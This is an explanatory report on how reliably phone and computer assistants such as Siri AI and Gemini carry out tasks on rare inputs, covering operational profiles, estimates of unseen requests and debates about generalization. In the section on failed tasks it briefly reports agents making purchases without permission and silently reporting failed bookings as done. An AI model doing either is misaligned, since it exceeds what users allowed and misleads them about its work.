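# Reliability of AI assistants on rare inputs when they carry out tasks on personal devices

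## Assistants that carry out tasks on a phone or computer

A device agent is an assistant that carries out requests by operating the apps on a user's phone or computer. If someone asks for a taxi or a repeat of last week's grocery order, it opens the right app, fills in the fields and presses the buttons. Older voice assistants handled a fixed set of commands that programmers had written in advance, such as starting a timer, playing a song or calling a contact. A device agent instead uses a generative model, a program that has learned from a very large number of examples to produce new output of the same kind. The output is usually text, which here includes instructions such as "tap here". Using a generative model lets the agent respond to wordings and situations that no programmer foresaw. It handles common requests well but fails more often when the wording, the app, the screen or the user's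 own data is unusual.

The main device agents on sale in December 2026 are Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini. Siri AI arrived in September with iOS 27, the current iPhone software (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*), after a delay that Viticci (2026) puts at two years in *iOS and iPadOS 27*. Gemini operates other companies' apps on Google's Pixel 10 and Pixel 11 phones and on some recent Samsung models (Singh, 2026, *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*). Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* lists Claude Cowork and Perplexity Personal Computer as agents of the same type for computers.

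### From the words to the ride

A request such as "book a ride so that I catch tomorrow's flight" states a goal but leaves out nearly all the details needed to book the ride. The agent has to work out the airport, the pickup time, the address and even which ride app to use.

Even interpreting the words is harder than it looks. "Catch" means arriving some time before departure, since the passenger still has to get through security. "Tomorrow" depends on when the person is speaking, and at half past midnight they may well mean the day that has already begun.

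The flight itself is somewhere in the user's personal context, meaning the messages, files, contacts, calendar and screen contents that a request depends on. After the update to iOS 27, an iPhone indexes its owner's emails and messages in advance, which takes a while but, as Engadget's *If you don't like using Siri* explains, goes faster when the phone is locked, charging and on Wi-Fi. MacRumors describes a coordinating program, the system orchestrator, that can draw on this index and on a "toolbox" of app actions. The index supports search by meaning as well as by exact words, so a query about a flight can find an airline's email that never uses the word "flight". It can also find both the original booking and a later notice of a changed departure, and only the notice has the right time.

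The assistant then makes a plan. For a 9:40 flight, the user should reach the airport by 7:40, and the drive takes 50 minutes, so the car has to come at 6:50. The assistant also chooses which app to use and what to do in it first. At this stage, Gemini may ask for missing details and may show the user an action plan to confirm, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*.

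The agent then repeatedly observes the current screen or data, chooses an action and carries it out. Each round is a step. Opening the ride app, typing the airport's name, picking the right terminal from the suggestions and switching from immediate to scheduled pickup are each one step. The number of steps is not fixed in advance, because a login page or an advertisement adds a few.

Before reporting back, the agent should compare the outcome with the request. For example, it should check that the ride is booked for tomorrow at 6:50, from the user's home to the airport on the ticket. If the same model makes and checks the booking, it may repeat the misreading that caused an error. Finally, the user gets a message such as "Your ride is booked for 6:50", and often looks at nothing else.

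Singh tried a simpler version of this request on a Pixel 10. He asked Gemini to find ride options to the airport in Uber and to tell him whether prices were unusually high. Gemini went through the app much as he would have and reported the price of each type of car, adding that no surge pricing applied. Singh was satisfied, and his test shows that the loop works on an ordinary phone with an ordinary app. But his request named the app and the destination, needed no search through his mail, and had no deadline. Google's list of example requests has "Book a ride to the airport" and "Schedule a ride for tomorrow" as separate items. The flight request combines them and adds a lookup and a subtraction.

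### Calling functions and tapping the screen

A device agent can act on an app either by calling a function that the app's developer has provided for this purpose or by operating the screen as a person would.

In function calling, the developer describes each action that the app offers, giving its name, its purpose, its inputs and their types. The operating system collects these descriptions. The model receives the ones that might apply, picks one and fills in the inputs. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the guide to the Android version, gives the example "Remind me to pick up my package at work today at 5 PM". The agent calls a function named createTask and passes it a title, a due time and a location. If the call is malformed, the function can return an error describing the problem. Google's sample code does this when a new task has neither a title nor any content. However, the function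 will still accept a well-formed call with the wrong details, such as a reminder set for 5 a.m. instead of 5 p.m.

Siri can use an app only if the developer has prepared the app for it, as the engineer Dan Niemeyer explains in Apple's talk for programmers, *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*. The developer must describe the app's content as "entities" (a message, a contact, a calendar event) and its actions as "intents", and both must follow Apple's predefined templates, called schemas. An action without a schema can still appear in other parts of the system, such as the Shortcuts app, but Siri cannot carry it out directly from a spoken request. A request that refers to the screen, such as "forward this message", works only if the developer has linked the visible row to the message it represents. If an app's data is too large or changes too fast to index, Siri passes the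 user's words to the app, which runs its own search without the matching by meaning that the index provides.

So the flight request could stall at the ride app for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. SlashGear's *4 Disadvantages Of Using The New Siri (And How To Switch Back)* reports that, about two months after the release of iOS 27, Siri could not provide a bank balance, the news from a family group chat in another company's messenger, or a summary of recent messages in a work app when the writer asked. These apps were one person's selection, though the writer used them daily.

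Screen control doesn't require the app developer's help. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, the assistant launches the app on a virtual display in the background, then repeatedly captures a screenshot, infers an action from it, and sends the app a simulated tap, swipe or typed text. The model has to specify where to tap. In the tutorial *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use*, it gives the position on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen, and a small program converts this to pixels. On a display 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, the grid position (500, 500) is roughly 540 pixels across and 1,200 down.

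McCullough, who runs product management for Android development at Google, writes in *The Intelligent OS* (2026) that Google has both methods because not every interaction has a dedicated integration yet. Google prefers to use a function where one exists. Gemini uses a connected app if that can complete the task, and uses the screen otherwise.

When an assistant operates an app through its screen, a redesigned menu, a pop-up or a button with an unfamiliar icon is a new problem for the model even if the app's underlying function has not changed. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes using Gemini to order food through the Indian delivery app Zomato. The app displayed an unrelated page about dark mode, which Gemini would not have encountered if it had ordered through a function call. Gemini left the page, found the restaurant and the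 dish, and chose the right portion size. Gemini can also operate only the apps that Google permits. Siddiqui found 114 on the list for the stable version of Android 17 on 12 November 2026. Zomato was on the list, but its rival Swiggy was not. Microsoft Word and Outlook were listed but did not work.

Singh's experience only partly supports the expectation that function calling is more dependable than screen control because a named input is harder to misread than a picture. Google's own services, which Gemini reaches through functions, worked perfectly for him, but among other companies' apps he found screen control less frustrating than the connected apps. Perhaps function calling works better than screen control only when the functions are capable enough and well described, but his impressions can't settle this.

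### Where the computation runs

A device agent operates apps on the device, but the model that chooses its actions may run elsewhere. Apple's 2026 models are an example of this division of work.

Apple built a family of five models with Google, called Apple Foundation Models (AFM) 3. Two are on-device models, which run on the phone or computer itself. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that together determine what a model outputs. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, far more than a phone can comfortably hold in its working memory, so Apple keeps the full set in flash storage, where photos and apps are also stored, and loads only part of it for each request. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time, a number that Apple fixes in advance for each kind of use.

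The other three models run on servers. AFM 3 Cloud does most of the general work, and a separate model makes and edits images. AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the most capable of the family, and Apple assigns it "agentic tool use", the chaining of function calls that a task like the airport ride requires. It runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres, under the privacy arrangement Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. In its description of the family, Apple does not say which model handles simpler requests, such as setting a reminder or switching on a light.

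An informal test suggests that even those requests need a connection. A SlashGear writer put an iPhone into airplane mode and tried dozens of Siri commands, and none worked. The writer used one phone, did not list the commands, and offered only a guess at the cause, which was that Siri contacts Apple's servers to find out how to handle a request before doing anything locally. A total failure offline shows that some step needs the network, but not which one, because a routing program on a server would produce the same result as a model on a server.

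When an assistant carries out a task on a device, a remote model often does the work, so a judgement about a small model on a phone does not apply to the assistant as a whole. A poor connection can therefore make a task fail. An older phone can too, because according to SlashGear only the iPhone Air, the iPhone Duo and the 17 Pro and 18 Pro models run AFM 3 Core Advanced, while older supported phones run the smaller model.

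### Rare inputs and failed tasks

What a generative model does well depends heavily on its training distribution, which is the range of examples it was trained on and their relative frequencies. Apple lists public and licensed material, data from dedicated studies and synthetic data (examples made by software) among its sources, and states that it does not use its customers' private data or interactions. The model has therefore not been trained on any particular owner's mailbox. Its training data presumably included many airline emails, but not the one a brother-in-law forwarded under the subject line "sorted!!", which the model has to process based on its similarity to the others.

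A long-tail input is a request, or a state of the device and its data, that is rare on its own, though all such inputs together may make up a large share of use. Examples include the forwarded email, a flight at ten past midnight, a city with two airports, and a ride app that displays new terms of service that morning. Few people encounter any particular one of these in a given week, but most people who use an assistant every day will eventually encounter something similar.

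The failure rate is the share of attempts in which the assistant does not do the task as asked, with requests weighted by how often they occur in real use. To see why the weighting matters, suppose that nine requests in ten are common ones, which fail 2% of the time, and one in ten is a long-tail input, which fails 30% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, and long-tail inputs account for five-eighths of failures. A test of only common requests would have reported 2%. The definition counts attempts rather than tasks because the same task can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. SlashGear's writer often saw Siri fail at a request and then complete it when asked again in exactly the same words.

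Some failures are obvious because the agent stops or asks for help, or the app displays an error. A silent failure is a failed task that the agent reports as done. Google's published list of mistakes that Gemini can make on the screen includes silent failures, along with tapping the wrong button, adding the wrong quantity to a cart and buying something without permission. In the airport example, the agent might book the car for 6:50 this evening, or for the right hour but the wrong terminal, and report success either way.

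A failed action tends to do more harm than a wrong answer in a chat, mainly because the agent acts on the error before the user can check it. If a chatbot gives the wrong departure time, the user can still compare it with the ticket. A device agent may use that time to arrange a pickup, make a booking and perhaps message whoever is meeting the user, and some of these actions are hard to undo. Google makes users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. Gemini does leave the final payment to the user, who can catch a wrong date at that point if they check it as well as the price.

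The difference is one of degree, because wrong answers can also do harm when people act on them, and a failed task may do little harm if the user notices at once. SlashGear's writer would do the task by hand in a couple of seconds. A failed booking that looks finished is more harmful, because the user stops thinking about it and finds out the next morning, when there may be no time to get another car.

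## Describing the requests and conditions the assistant will meet

How often a device agent fails depends on what people ask it to do and on the conditions at the time, meaning the state of the device and its apps and the user's personal context. Estimating the failure rate in real use therefore requires a list of the kinds of request and condition that occur, along with how often each occurs. Software engineers call this list an operational profile, and they were writing them for telephone services long before smartphones were common.

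### Writing an operational profile

Almost any program has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, and changing a single bit can turn an input that works into one that fails. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, addressed this by treating inputs as random draws, some more likely than others, and choosing test cases in proportion to those likelihoods. The results support a statistical statement about future use, even though the tester has tried only a tiny fraction of the inputs.

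*How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives a complete profile of the eleven operations in Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Forwarding an answered voice call for a subscriber without a pager makes up 18% of use. Fax calls make up 15%, adding a subscriber makes up 0.05%, and recovering from a hardware failure accounts for one operation in a million. The seven most common operations account for 99% of use.

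Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial that follows Musa's course, describes five steps:

1. List everyone and everything that can start an operation, including other systems.
2. List the operations that each of them starts.
3. Have experts check the list.
4. Find out how often each operation occurs.
5. Divide each rate by the total.

If 2,000 of the 50,000 requests in an assistant's log for a week are for rides, rides get a share of 0.04. Williams expects a list of 20 to several hundred operations, at about half an hour of staff time each. The request rates can come from an earlier version's logs, a similar product or the business plan. If there is no data, the engineers estimate the rates, and they may group the low-probability operations and give them equal shares. That shortcut is riskier for a device agent than for a telephone service, because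 most of the failures may be in the grouped operations.

Musa wrote in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* that even a profile with errors was far better than none. He taught courses in the method, but an example from Williams supports him. A program has two operations, one with 90% of the use and one with 10%, and each has ten faults. The team has ten hours and needs one hour to fix each fault. Splitting the time evenly leaves five faults in each operation, for a total of 5 when weighted by use (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5). Splitting it by use leaves one fault in the common operation and nine in the rare one, for a weighted total of 1.8 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9).

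This calculation treats all faults as equally harmful. Musa made an exception for critical operations, which got extra tests however rare they were. Without this exception, recovery from hardware failure would have received 0.0005 of one test case, out of 500 for Fone Follower. An assistant's payments and deletions need the same exception.

A device agent's profile also has to cover conditions, which Fone Follower's profile hardly did. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, split the profile into a usage profile and a configuration profile. For an assistant, these correspond roughly to requests and conditions. The split is convenient because the two lists can come from different data, but multiplying their shares is only correct if requests and conditions are independent. If 4% of requests are for rides and 5% of requests come from phones abroad,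 multiplying gives 0.2% for rides requested abroad. But travellers need more rides, and if a fifth of ride requests come from abroad, the true share is 0.8%.

Machine-learning testers were late to adopt operational profiles. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) found only two recent works that explicitly considered the profile in testing. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) applies the idea to services built on language models, but offers a research agenda rather than a validated method.

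### Ways for an input to be rare

The ordinary request "Book a ride so that I catch tomorrow's flight" can become a rare input in several ways. Each requires different data, and a log of users' words covers only one of them well.

| What is rare | Example | Where its frequency might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or language | The user switches from English to Welsh halfway through | Request logs |
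| App or app version | The only taxi firm in town has its own app, last updated two years ago | Installation counts |
| Screen state | A low-battery warning covers the booking button | Recordings from volunteers or trial phones |
| Personal data | The mailbox has two flights for tomorrow, one of them a daughter's | Counts made on the phone, or volunteers |
| Device settings | Very large text pushes the confirmation button off the screen | System statistics |

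An input that is rare across all users may be routine for one of them. A Welsh speaker may switch languages every day, and a person who needs very large text has it on for every request. Two people can therefore run the same software and have very different chances of hitting a fault, which is why Zhao argues that a reliability claim should name the users it covers.

Ordinary features can also be rare in combination. Suppose there are twenty mildly unusual features, such as a second language, large text or a shared calendar, and each is present in one request in ten, independently of the others. A particular set of three, with none of the other seventeen, then occurs about once in 6,000 requests, yet nearly a third of all requests have three or more features. Real features are not independent (someone with a bilingual keyboard probably has bilingual contacts too), so the true share could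 be quite different. Even so, a test set can easily include every feature and still miss most combinations.

### How unevenly people use apps and assistants

The frequencies of many things people choose among roughly follow the pattern the linguist George Zipf described for words. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. In the general form of Zipf's law, the frequency of the item at rank k is proportional to 1/k^a, where a is a constant, often near 1. Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that frequencies fall slowly enough that the rare items together make up a large share of the total.

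If an assistant received 1,000 kinds of request and they followed the law with a = 1, the top kind would make up 13% of requests and the top ten 39%. The 900 kinds below the hundredth would make up 31%, though each would make up less than 0.14%. With 10,000 kinds, everything below the hundredth would make up 47%. So a team that tests the hundred most common kinds can't tell how much of real use it has covered without knowing how many kinds there are in total.

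App use shows the same imbalance. *Mining Behavioral Patterns from Millions of Android Users* (2017) found that about 3% of Android apps accounted for 95% of downloads. *Real World Longitudinal iOS App Usage Study at Scale* (2019) found that 38 apps took up 52.6% of usage time on iPhones and 46.8% on iPads, leaving about half for all other apps. A power law such as Zipf's forms a straight line when rank and frequency are both plotted on logarithmic scales, but real data often bend away from that line among the most and least popular items.

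Individual users also favour a few apps. In *Apps, Places and People* (2019), people used one of their top two apps more than 40% of the time. But the average user in *Context-Based Prediction of App Usage* (2015) opened 17.6 apps a month that were not in the dock or on the home screen. A predictor that always suggested a user's four most-used apps did very well on those four and very badly on the rest.

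These studies are old, and they measured people operating apps by hand. Time spent in an app is a weak guide to what people ask of an assistant. Someone may watch videos for an hour a day without help, but want the assistant mainly for a parking app they use for a minute a week.

Recent data on assistants are scarce. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one person with Down syndrome over a long period. Music was the largest category of requests, followed by device control and a broad "other" group that included ambiguous, incomplete and fragmentary requests. One person's log can't give population frequencies, but the size of the "other" group is notable. For agents in general, *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a study of a model marketplace in which programming accounted for 58% of the text processed, and reports little evidence on how common action-taking agents are. Anyone outside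 the companies who writes a profile for a phone assistant today will have to estimate much of it.

### Estimating what a log has missed

Even a company with a large log has not seen every kind of request. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the missing share while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a log has N requests, and N₁ kinds of request appear in it exactly once, then

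chance that the next request is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

To see why, we can remove one request from the log at random and look for others of its kind. If there are none, that request would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest of the log. This is true of exactly N₁ of the N requests. The next request to arrive relates to the full log in almost the same way as the removed request relates to the rest.

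The algebra confirms this. If kind i has a true probability pᵢ, the chance that it appears exactly once in N independent requests is N pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by N gives

E[N₁] / N = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

Each term on the right is the chance that a request is of kind i, multiplied by the chance that none of the N − 1 requests before it was of that kind. The sum is therefore the chance that request N is of a kind not seen before. We want this chance for request N + 1, which is almost the same in a large log.

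If 1,800 of 10,000 logged requests are singletons, meaning their kind appears only once in the log, then an estimated 18% of new requests will be of kinds not yet seen. The profile therefore needs a line that gives unseen kinds a share of 0.18, and the shares of the seen kinds must add up to 0.82. Dividing each kind's count by 10,000 would leave no share for unseen kinds. The estimate does not give the number of unseen kinds or the assistant's success rate on them, although researchers have used similar singleton counts to bound a model's errors on facts seen once in training.

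Retries like those of SlashGear's writer can distort the count. If users had immediately repeated 300 of the 1,800 singletons, the log would have 1,500 singletons in 10,300 entries, and the estimate would drop to 14.6%. Rare requests probably fail more often and are therefore retried more often, so the error would make the tail look smaller than it is. Counting a request and its retries as one entry avoids this.

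Google can measure what share of its search queries are new by comparing each day's queries with past ones. Search Engine Land's *Google reaffirms 15% of searches are new, never been searched before* quotes a company statement that puts the share at 15% of each day's searches, out of trillions a year. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) traces the figure back to 2013 and gives 25% for 2007. People evidently keep typing new queries however long the log gets, partly because there are always new things to ask about. But searches are not requests to operate an app, and many of the new ones may be old questions in new words.

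The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst defines a kind of request. If every distinct wording counts as a kind, the same 10,000 requests might contain 6,000 singletons, which gives 60%. If a kind is an action in a particular app, there might be 1,800, as in the example, which gives 18%. If a kind is just an action, such as "order food", there might be 30, which gives 0.3%. All three estimates can be correct, because each applies to a different definition of a kind.

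For testing, it is useful to treat two inputs as the same kind if there is good reason to expect similar failure rates. Alarms for 6:45 and 6:50 can go together, but two wordings of the same request may need to be separated. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, varied by up to 76 percentage points across prompt formats with the same meaning. Newer models may vary much less. Zhao suggests keeping the profile fairly coarse and separately describing how users vary the wording and format within each kind, taking care not to count the same variation twice. If the kinds are very narrow, most have too few examples to estimate a success rate.

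### A good average with a poor tail

Suppose users make 1,000 requests. Of these, 900 are common and succeed 97% of the time, and 100 are rare and succeed 50% of the time. The assistant completes 873 common requests and 50 rare ones, for an overall success rate of 92.3%. But the rare requests, which are a tenth of the total, account for 50 of the 77 failures.

The tail failure rate, which counts only long-tail inputs, is 50% here, but the headline figure doesn't show this. Halving the failure rate on common requests would prevent 13 or 14 failures, while halving it on rare ones would prevent 25. For someone whose requests are 30% rare, the same assistant succeeds only 82.9% of the time. Zhao describes a real case of this effect. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability changed substantially with the assumed mix of the two, which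 was illustrative, like the mix here.

Amazon had a similar concern about Alexa. In *Handling Long-Tail Queries with Slice-Aware Conversational Systems*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2021) wrote rules to identify selected rare intents and built a model that monitored its performance on them separately. On de-identified live traffic, the model did better on the rare intents and maintained its overall performance.

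Not every rare failure deserves its own repair. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. The rare tenth in the example deserves attention because its requests fail so often as a group. A repair that helps with many unfamiliar screens could therefore greatly reduce the total number of failures, whereas a patch for one strange screen would barely change it.

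### What goes wrong with logs

People stop asking for things that don't work, so a log of their requests underestimates the demand for harder tasks. *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023) reports interviews in which six users described their successful exchanges with Alexa as short commands that it obeyed, such as turning on a light, and three found longer conversations difficult. When people stop making requests that fail, an assistant can also appear to improve. If users in the example above gave up on half of their rare requests, the assistant would complete 898 of 950 requests, and its overall completion rate would rise from 92.3% to 94.5% without any change to the software.

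One way to find the missing demand is to ask people what they would want. Participants in *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (2021) wrote out conversations with an ideal assistant. The user's part averaged about 2.6 turns and 21 words per conversation, much more than a simple command like "turn on the light". The assistant spoke first in about 8% of the conversations, and a log of user requests would not record how those began. However, people may imagine conversations they would never bother to have.

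Demand also grows when a product gets better. Reid (2025) claims in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that Google's AI features let people ask questions they could never ask before. A year after Google launched AI Mode, its conversational search, Mohan (2026) reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* that its queries had more than doubled every quarter. Both are Google executives describing their own product, but if assistants follow the same pattern, a profile from the old Siri will understate the difficult requests that Siri AI receives.

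Privacy rules may let a company log the words of a request but not the conditions that made it hard, such as what was in the mailbox or on the screen. Some rules would also make the Good-Turing estimate wrong. If a company may keep only the kinds of request that at least fifty people have made, its log has no singletons, and the formula gives a chance of zero that the next request is of a new kind. The company therefore has to count requests before filtering them, perhaps on the phones themselves. Volunteers can agree to fuller recording, but they may not use their phones the way other people do.

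Finally, profiles go out of date. In the iOS study, the categories of app that people used had been stable since early 2015, but use of individual apps shifted considerably, and use of Apple Mail fell markedly. An assistant that works through the screen is more vulnerable to such changes than these figures suggest, because a redesign can change the condition for every user of an app overnight, even though their requests stay the same. Zhao recommends dating each profile, recording its gaps and deciding in advance which changes call for an update. For a device agent, these would include a new version of the operating system, a redesign of a popular app and any change to the list of apps that the agent may operate.

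A new product has no log of its own, so its first profile is partly a guess. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) shows that the best test plan for one profile can do badly under another, and favours plans that work well across all the plausible profiles. A tester can also include a larger share of rare cases than the profile does and then reweight the results to match the profile, which is called sampling by stratum. Because the weights still come from the profile, an uncertain profile calls for a range of results. If the share of rare cases in the example could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the success rate could range from 94.7% down to 87.6%.

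## Predicting where the model will fail: what it learned and how far that carries

An operational profile shows which requests and conditions are rare, but rarity alone is a poor predictor of failure. Few people ask for an alarm at 4:37 a.m., yet almost any assistant should be able to set one. To predict which rare inputs will cause trouble, we need some account of what the model learned in training and how far that generalizes to new cases. According to the best-known account, generative models only interpolate, meaning that they answer a new case based on its similarity to nearby training cases.

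### The argument from outliers

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model answers a new case by its likeness to cases in its training data.
2. Real use keeps producing cases unlike those in the training data.
3. The further a case lies from the training data, the less accurate the model is.
4. So more data alone will not make a model dependable enough to act unsupervised.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued along these lines for about thirty years. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, a blog post quoted in Mind Matters (2024), he writes that current machine learning is "lousy at outliers". His main example is a crash in which a driverless car's software failed to recognise an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, explained that the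 software had not trained on pictures of them, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus concludes that a driver needs a general rule against running into big things, and that neural networks have no good way of acquiring such rules.

Marcus's third premise comes from experiments with small neural networks in the 1990s. The networks handled cases slightly beyond their training examples but made systematic errors on cases far beyond them. He and the psychologist Steven Pinker had already argued that people learn irregular past tenses (sing, sang) by similarity, but form regular ones by a rule, "add -ed", that works even for newly invented verbs. Marcus wants AI to combine similarity and rules likewise.

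*The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argues that simply making models larger has failed to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Marcus usually applies this conclusion to general intelligence. Booking taxis reliably is a much more modest goal, so his argument might not hold for a phone assistant even if he is right about general intelligence.

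In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to Marcus by pointing to his past examples. Marcus had published lists of errors made by GPT, OpenAI's language model, and later versions quickly fixed most of them. Marcus granted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had risen from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but maintained that the underlying problem remained. This is a large concession for someone judging a device agent, because the agent's failure rate depends on its chances of success on particular requests. If those chances keep rising for rare requests too, the assistant becomes more reliable regardless of how it works internally.

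The word "alone" in the conclusion also matters, because a device agent is already partly the kind of hybrid Marcus recommends. It can pass its arithmetic to a calculator and its bookings to an app's own functions. Marcus points out that calculators always get large multiplications right because they follow a rule that covers every case. The argument applies most directly where the model itself has to interpret the request, read the screen and choose the action.

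### What "interpolation" means

The usual mathematical definition of interpolation and extrapolation uses the convex hull of the training data. If the training cases are nails in a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new case inside the band is interpolation, and one outside it is extrapolation. The definition works in any number of dimensions, with one for each number that describes a case.

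When inputs have many dimensions, almost every new input requires extrapolation. The earlier example had twenty mildly unusual features, such as large text, each either present or absent. Each combination is a corner of a twenty-dimensional cube, which has 1,048,576 corners, and no corner lies inside the hull of the others. A model trained on every combination except one would still be extrapolating on the last, even if it differed from a familiar phone setup only in having large text.

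The same thing happens with continuous measurements. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about

2^(d/2) / d

of them. Used as a rough guide, this gives about 1,100 points for 30 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. A phone screenshot has millions of pixels.

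Real images may fill only a small part of the space of possible pixels, and a trained network may convert them into something simpler, so Balestriero and colleagues also looked inside ResNet18, an image-recognition network that describes each picture with 512 numbers. When they used ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, lay inside the hull of the training pictures. The share fell to 26% with twenty numbers and 1% with thirty. Image classifiers still do very well on such test pictures, so being outside the hull is almost no help in predicting failure. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that new cases can fall outside the hull even when they come from the same source as the training data.

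This refutes the claim that models work only inside the hull. It doesn't refute Marcus's version, which is about cases "far enough" from the training examples, but his version needs a measure of distance, and there are several candidates.

**Distance from the hull.** *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, lie outside the convex hull of the training set but fairly near it. The extent of extrapolation was about 27% of the hull's diameter. For a device agent, distance in pixels can be a badly misleading measure of how much the task has changed. Dark mode changes nearly every pixel but leaves the task the same. If one digit in a departure time is different, only a few pixels change, but so does the correct booking.

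**Likelihood.** *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) counts a statement as long-tail if a language model gives it a lower probability than comparable statements. In that study, GPT-4 was 21% worse at spotting incorrect statements when they were long-tail. A tester can compute this measure without the training data, as long as some model's probabilities are available.

**Frequency.** Here the question is how many training documents bear on the case. This is easy to interpret, but companies rarely let outsiders count.

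In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) measure how much the inputs in training and in use differ by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that training and use give to the same set of inputs. If the training screens were 70% ordinary pages, 25% login pages and 5% pop-ups, and the screens in use are 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance is half the sum of the differences, or (20 + 5 + 15) / 2 = 20 percentage points.

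Total variation limits how much an agent's failure rate can differ between the two mixes. The inputs on which the agent fails form a set, and the probability of that set can differ by at most 20 points. An agent that fails on 2% of the training mix will therefore fail on at most 22% of the mix in use. Zhao and colleagues state a looser bound that also allows for a limited sample. Both bounds limit how much worse the agent can get but don't show that it gets worse at all, so the third premise still needs experiments.

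### Rare facts

The clearest evidence that frequency in the training data matters comes from factual questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested models whose training text was public. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, it counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

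The count is rough. In a hand check of 300 documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Two further tests provide evidence against a more serious concern, that questions about obscure things may simply be harder. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. When the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many documents, so the documents themselves made a difference.

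Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend line for BLOOM and estimated that it would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times its actual size, to match people on these facts. Their introduction gives 10^15 as an example, and the thousandfold gap is a reason not to rely on either number. The models are also outdated now, but the general pattern has lasted. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of earlier research, describes persistent failures on infrequent, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge even as average performance has improved.

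All of this concerns recall, but device agents can look up much of what they need. For example, the user's flight time wasn't in the training documents, but the agent can read it in an email. Agents rely more on memory for things like the meaning of an unusual icon or a particular bank's term for a standing order.

### Unlikely answers

A model can also fail on a rare case when it has all the information it needs. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. From this, McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a model would do better when the task, the input or the correct answer was common in such text, even if the task had a fixed rule that made frequency irrelevant.

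Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks chosen to cause errors. One was a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 places appear in internet text over a hundred times as often as shifts of 12. When GPT-4 was given the same sentence in both ciphers, it correctly decoded the 13-place version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but decoded the 12-place version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

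| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Probability of the correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 is an old model, and today's should do much better on all four tasks, but the direction of its errors is still instructive. When the correct answer was unusual, GPT-4 often gave a similar but more common one. Asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that appears far more often in text. On a phone, the same kind of error would change an order for 11 pizzas to 10, or put a flight at ten past midnight on the wrong day because that day looks more natural. Many such errors would go unnoticed because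 the results look plausible.

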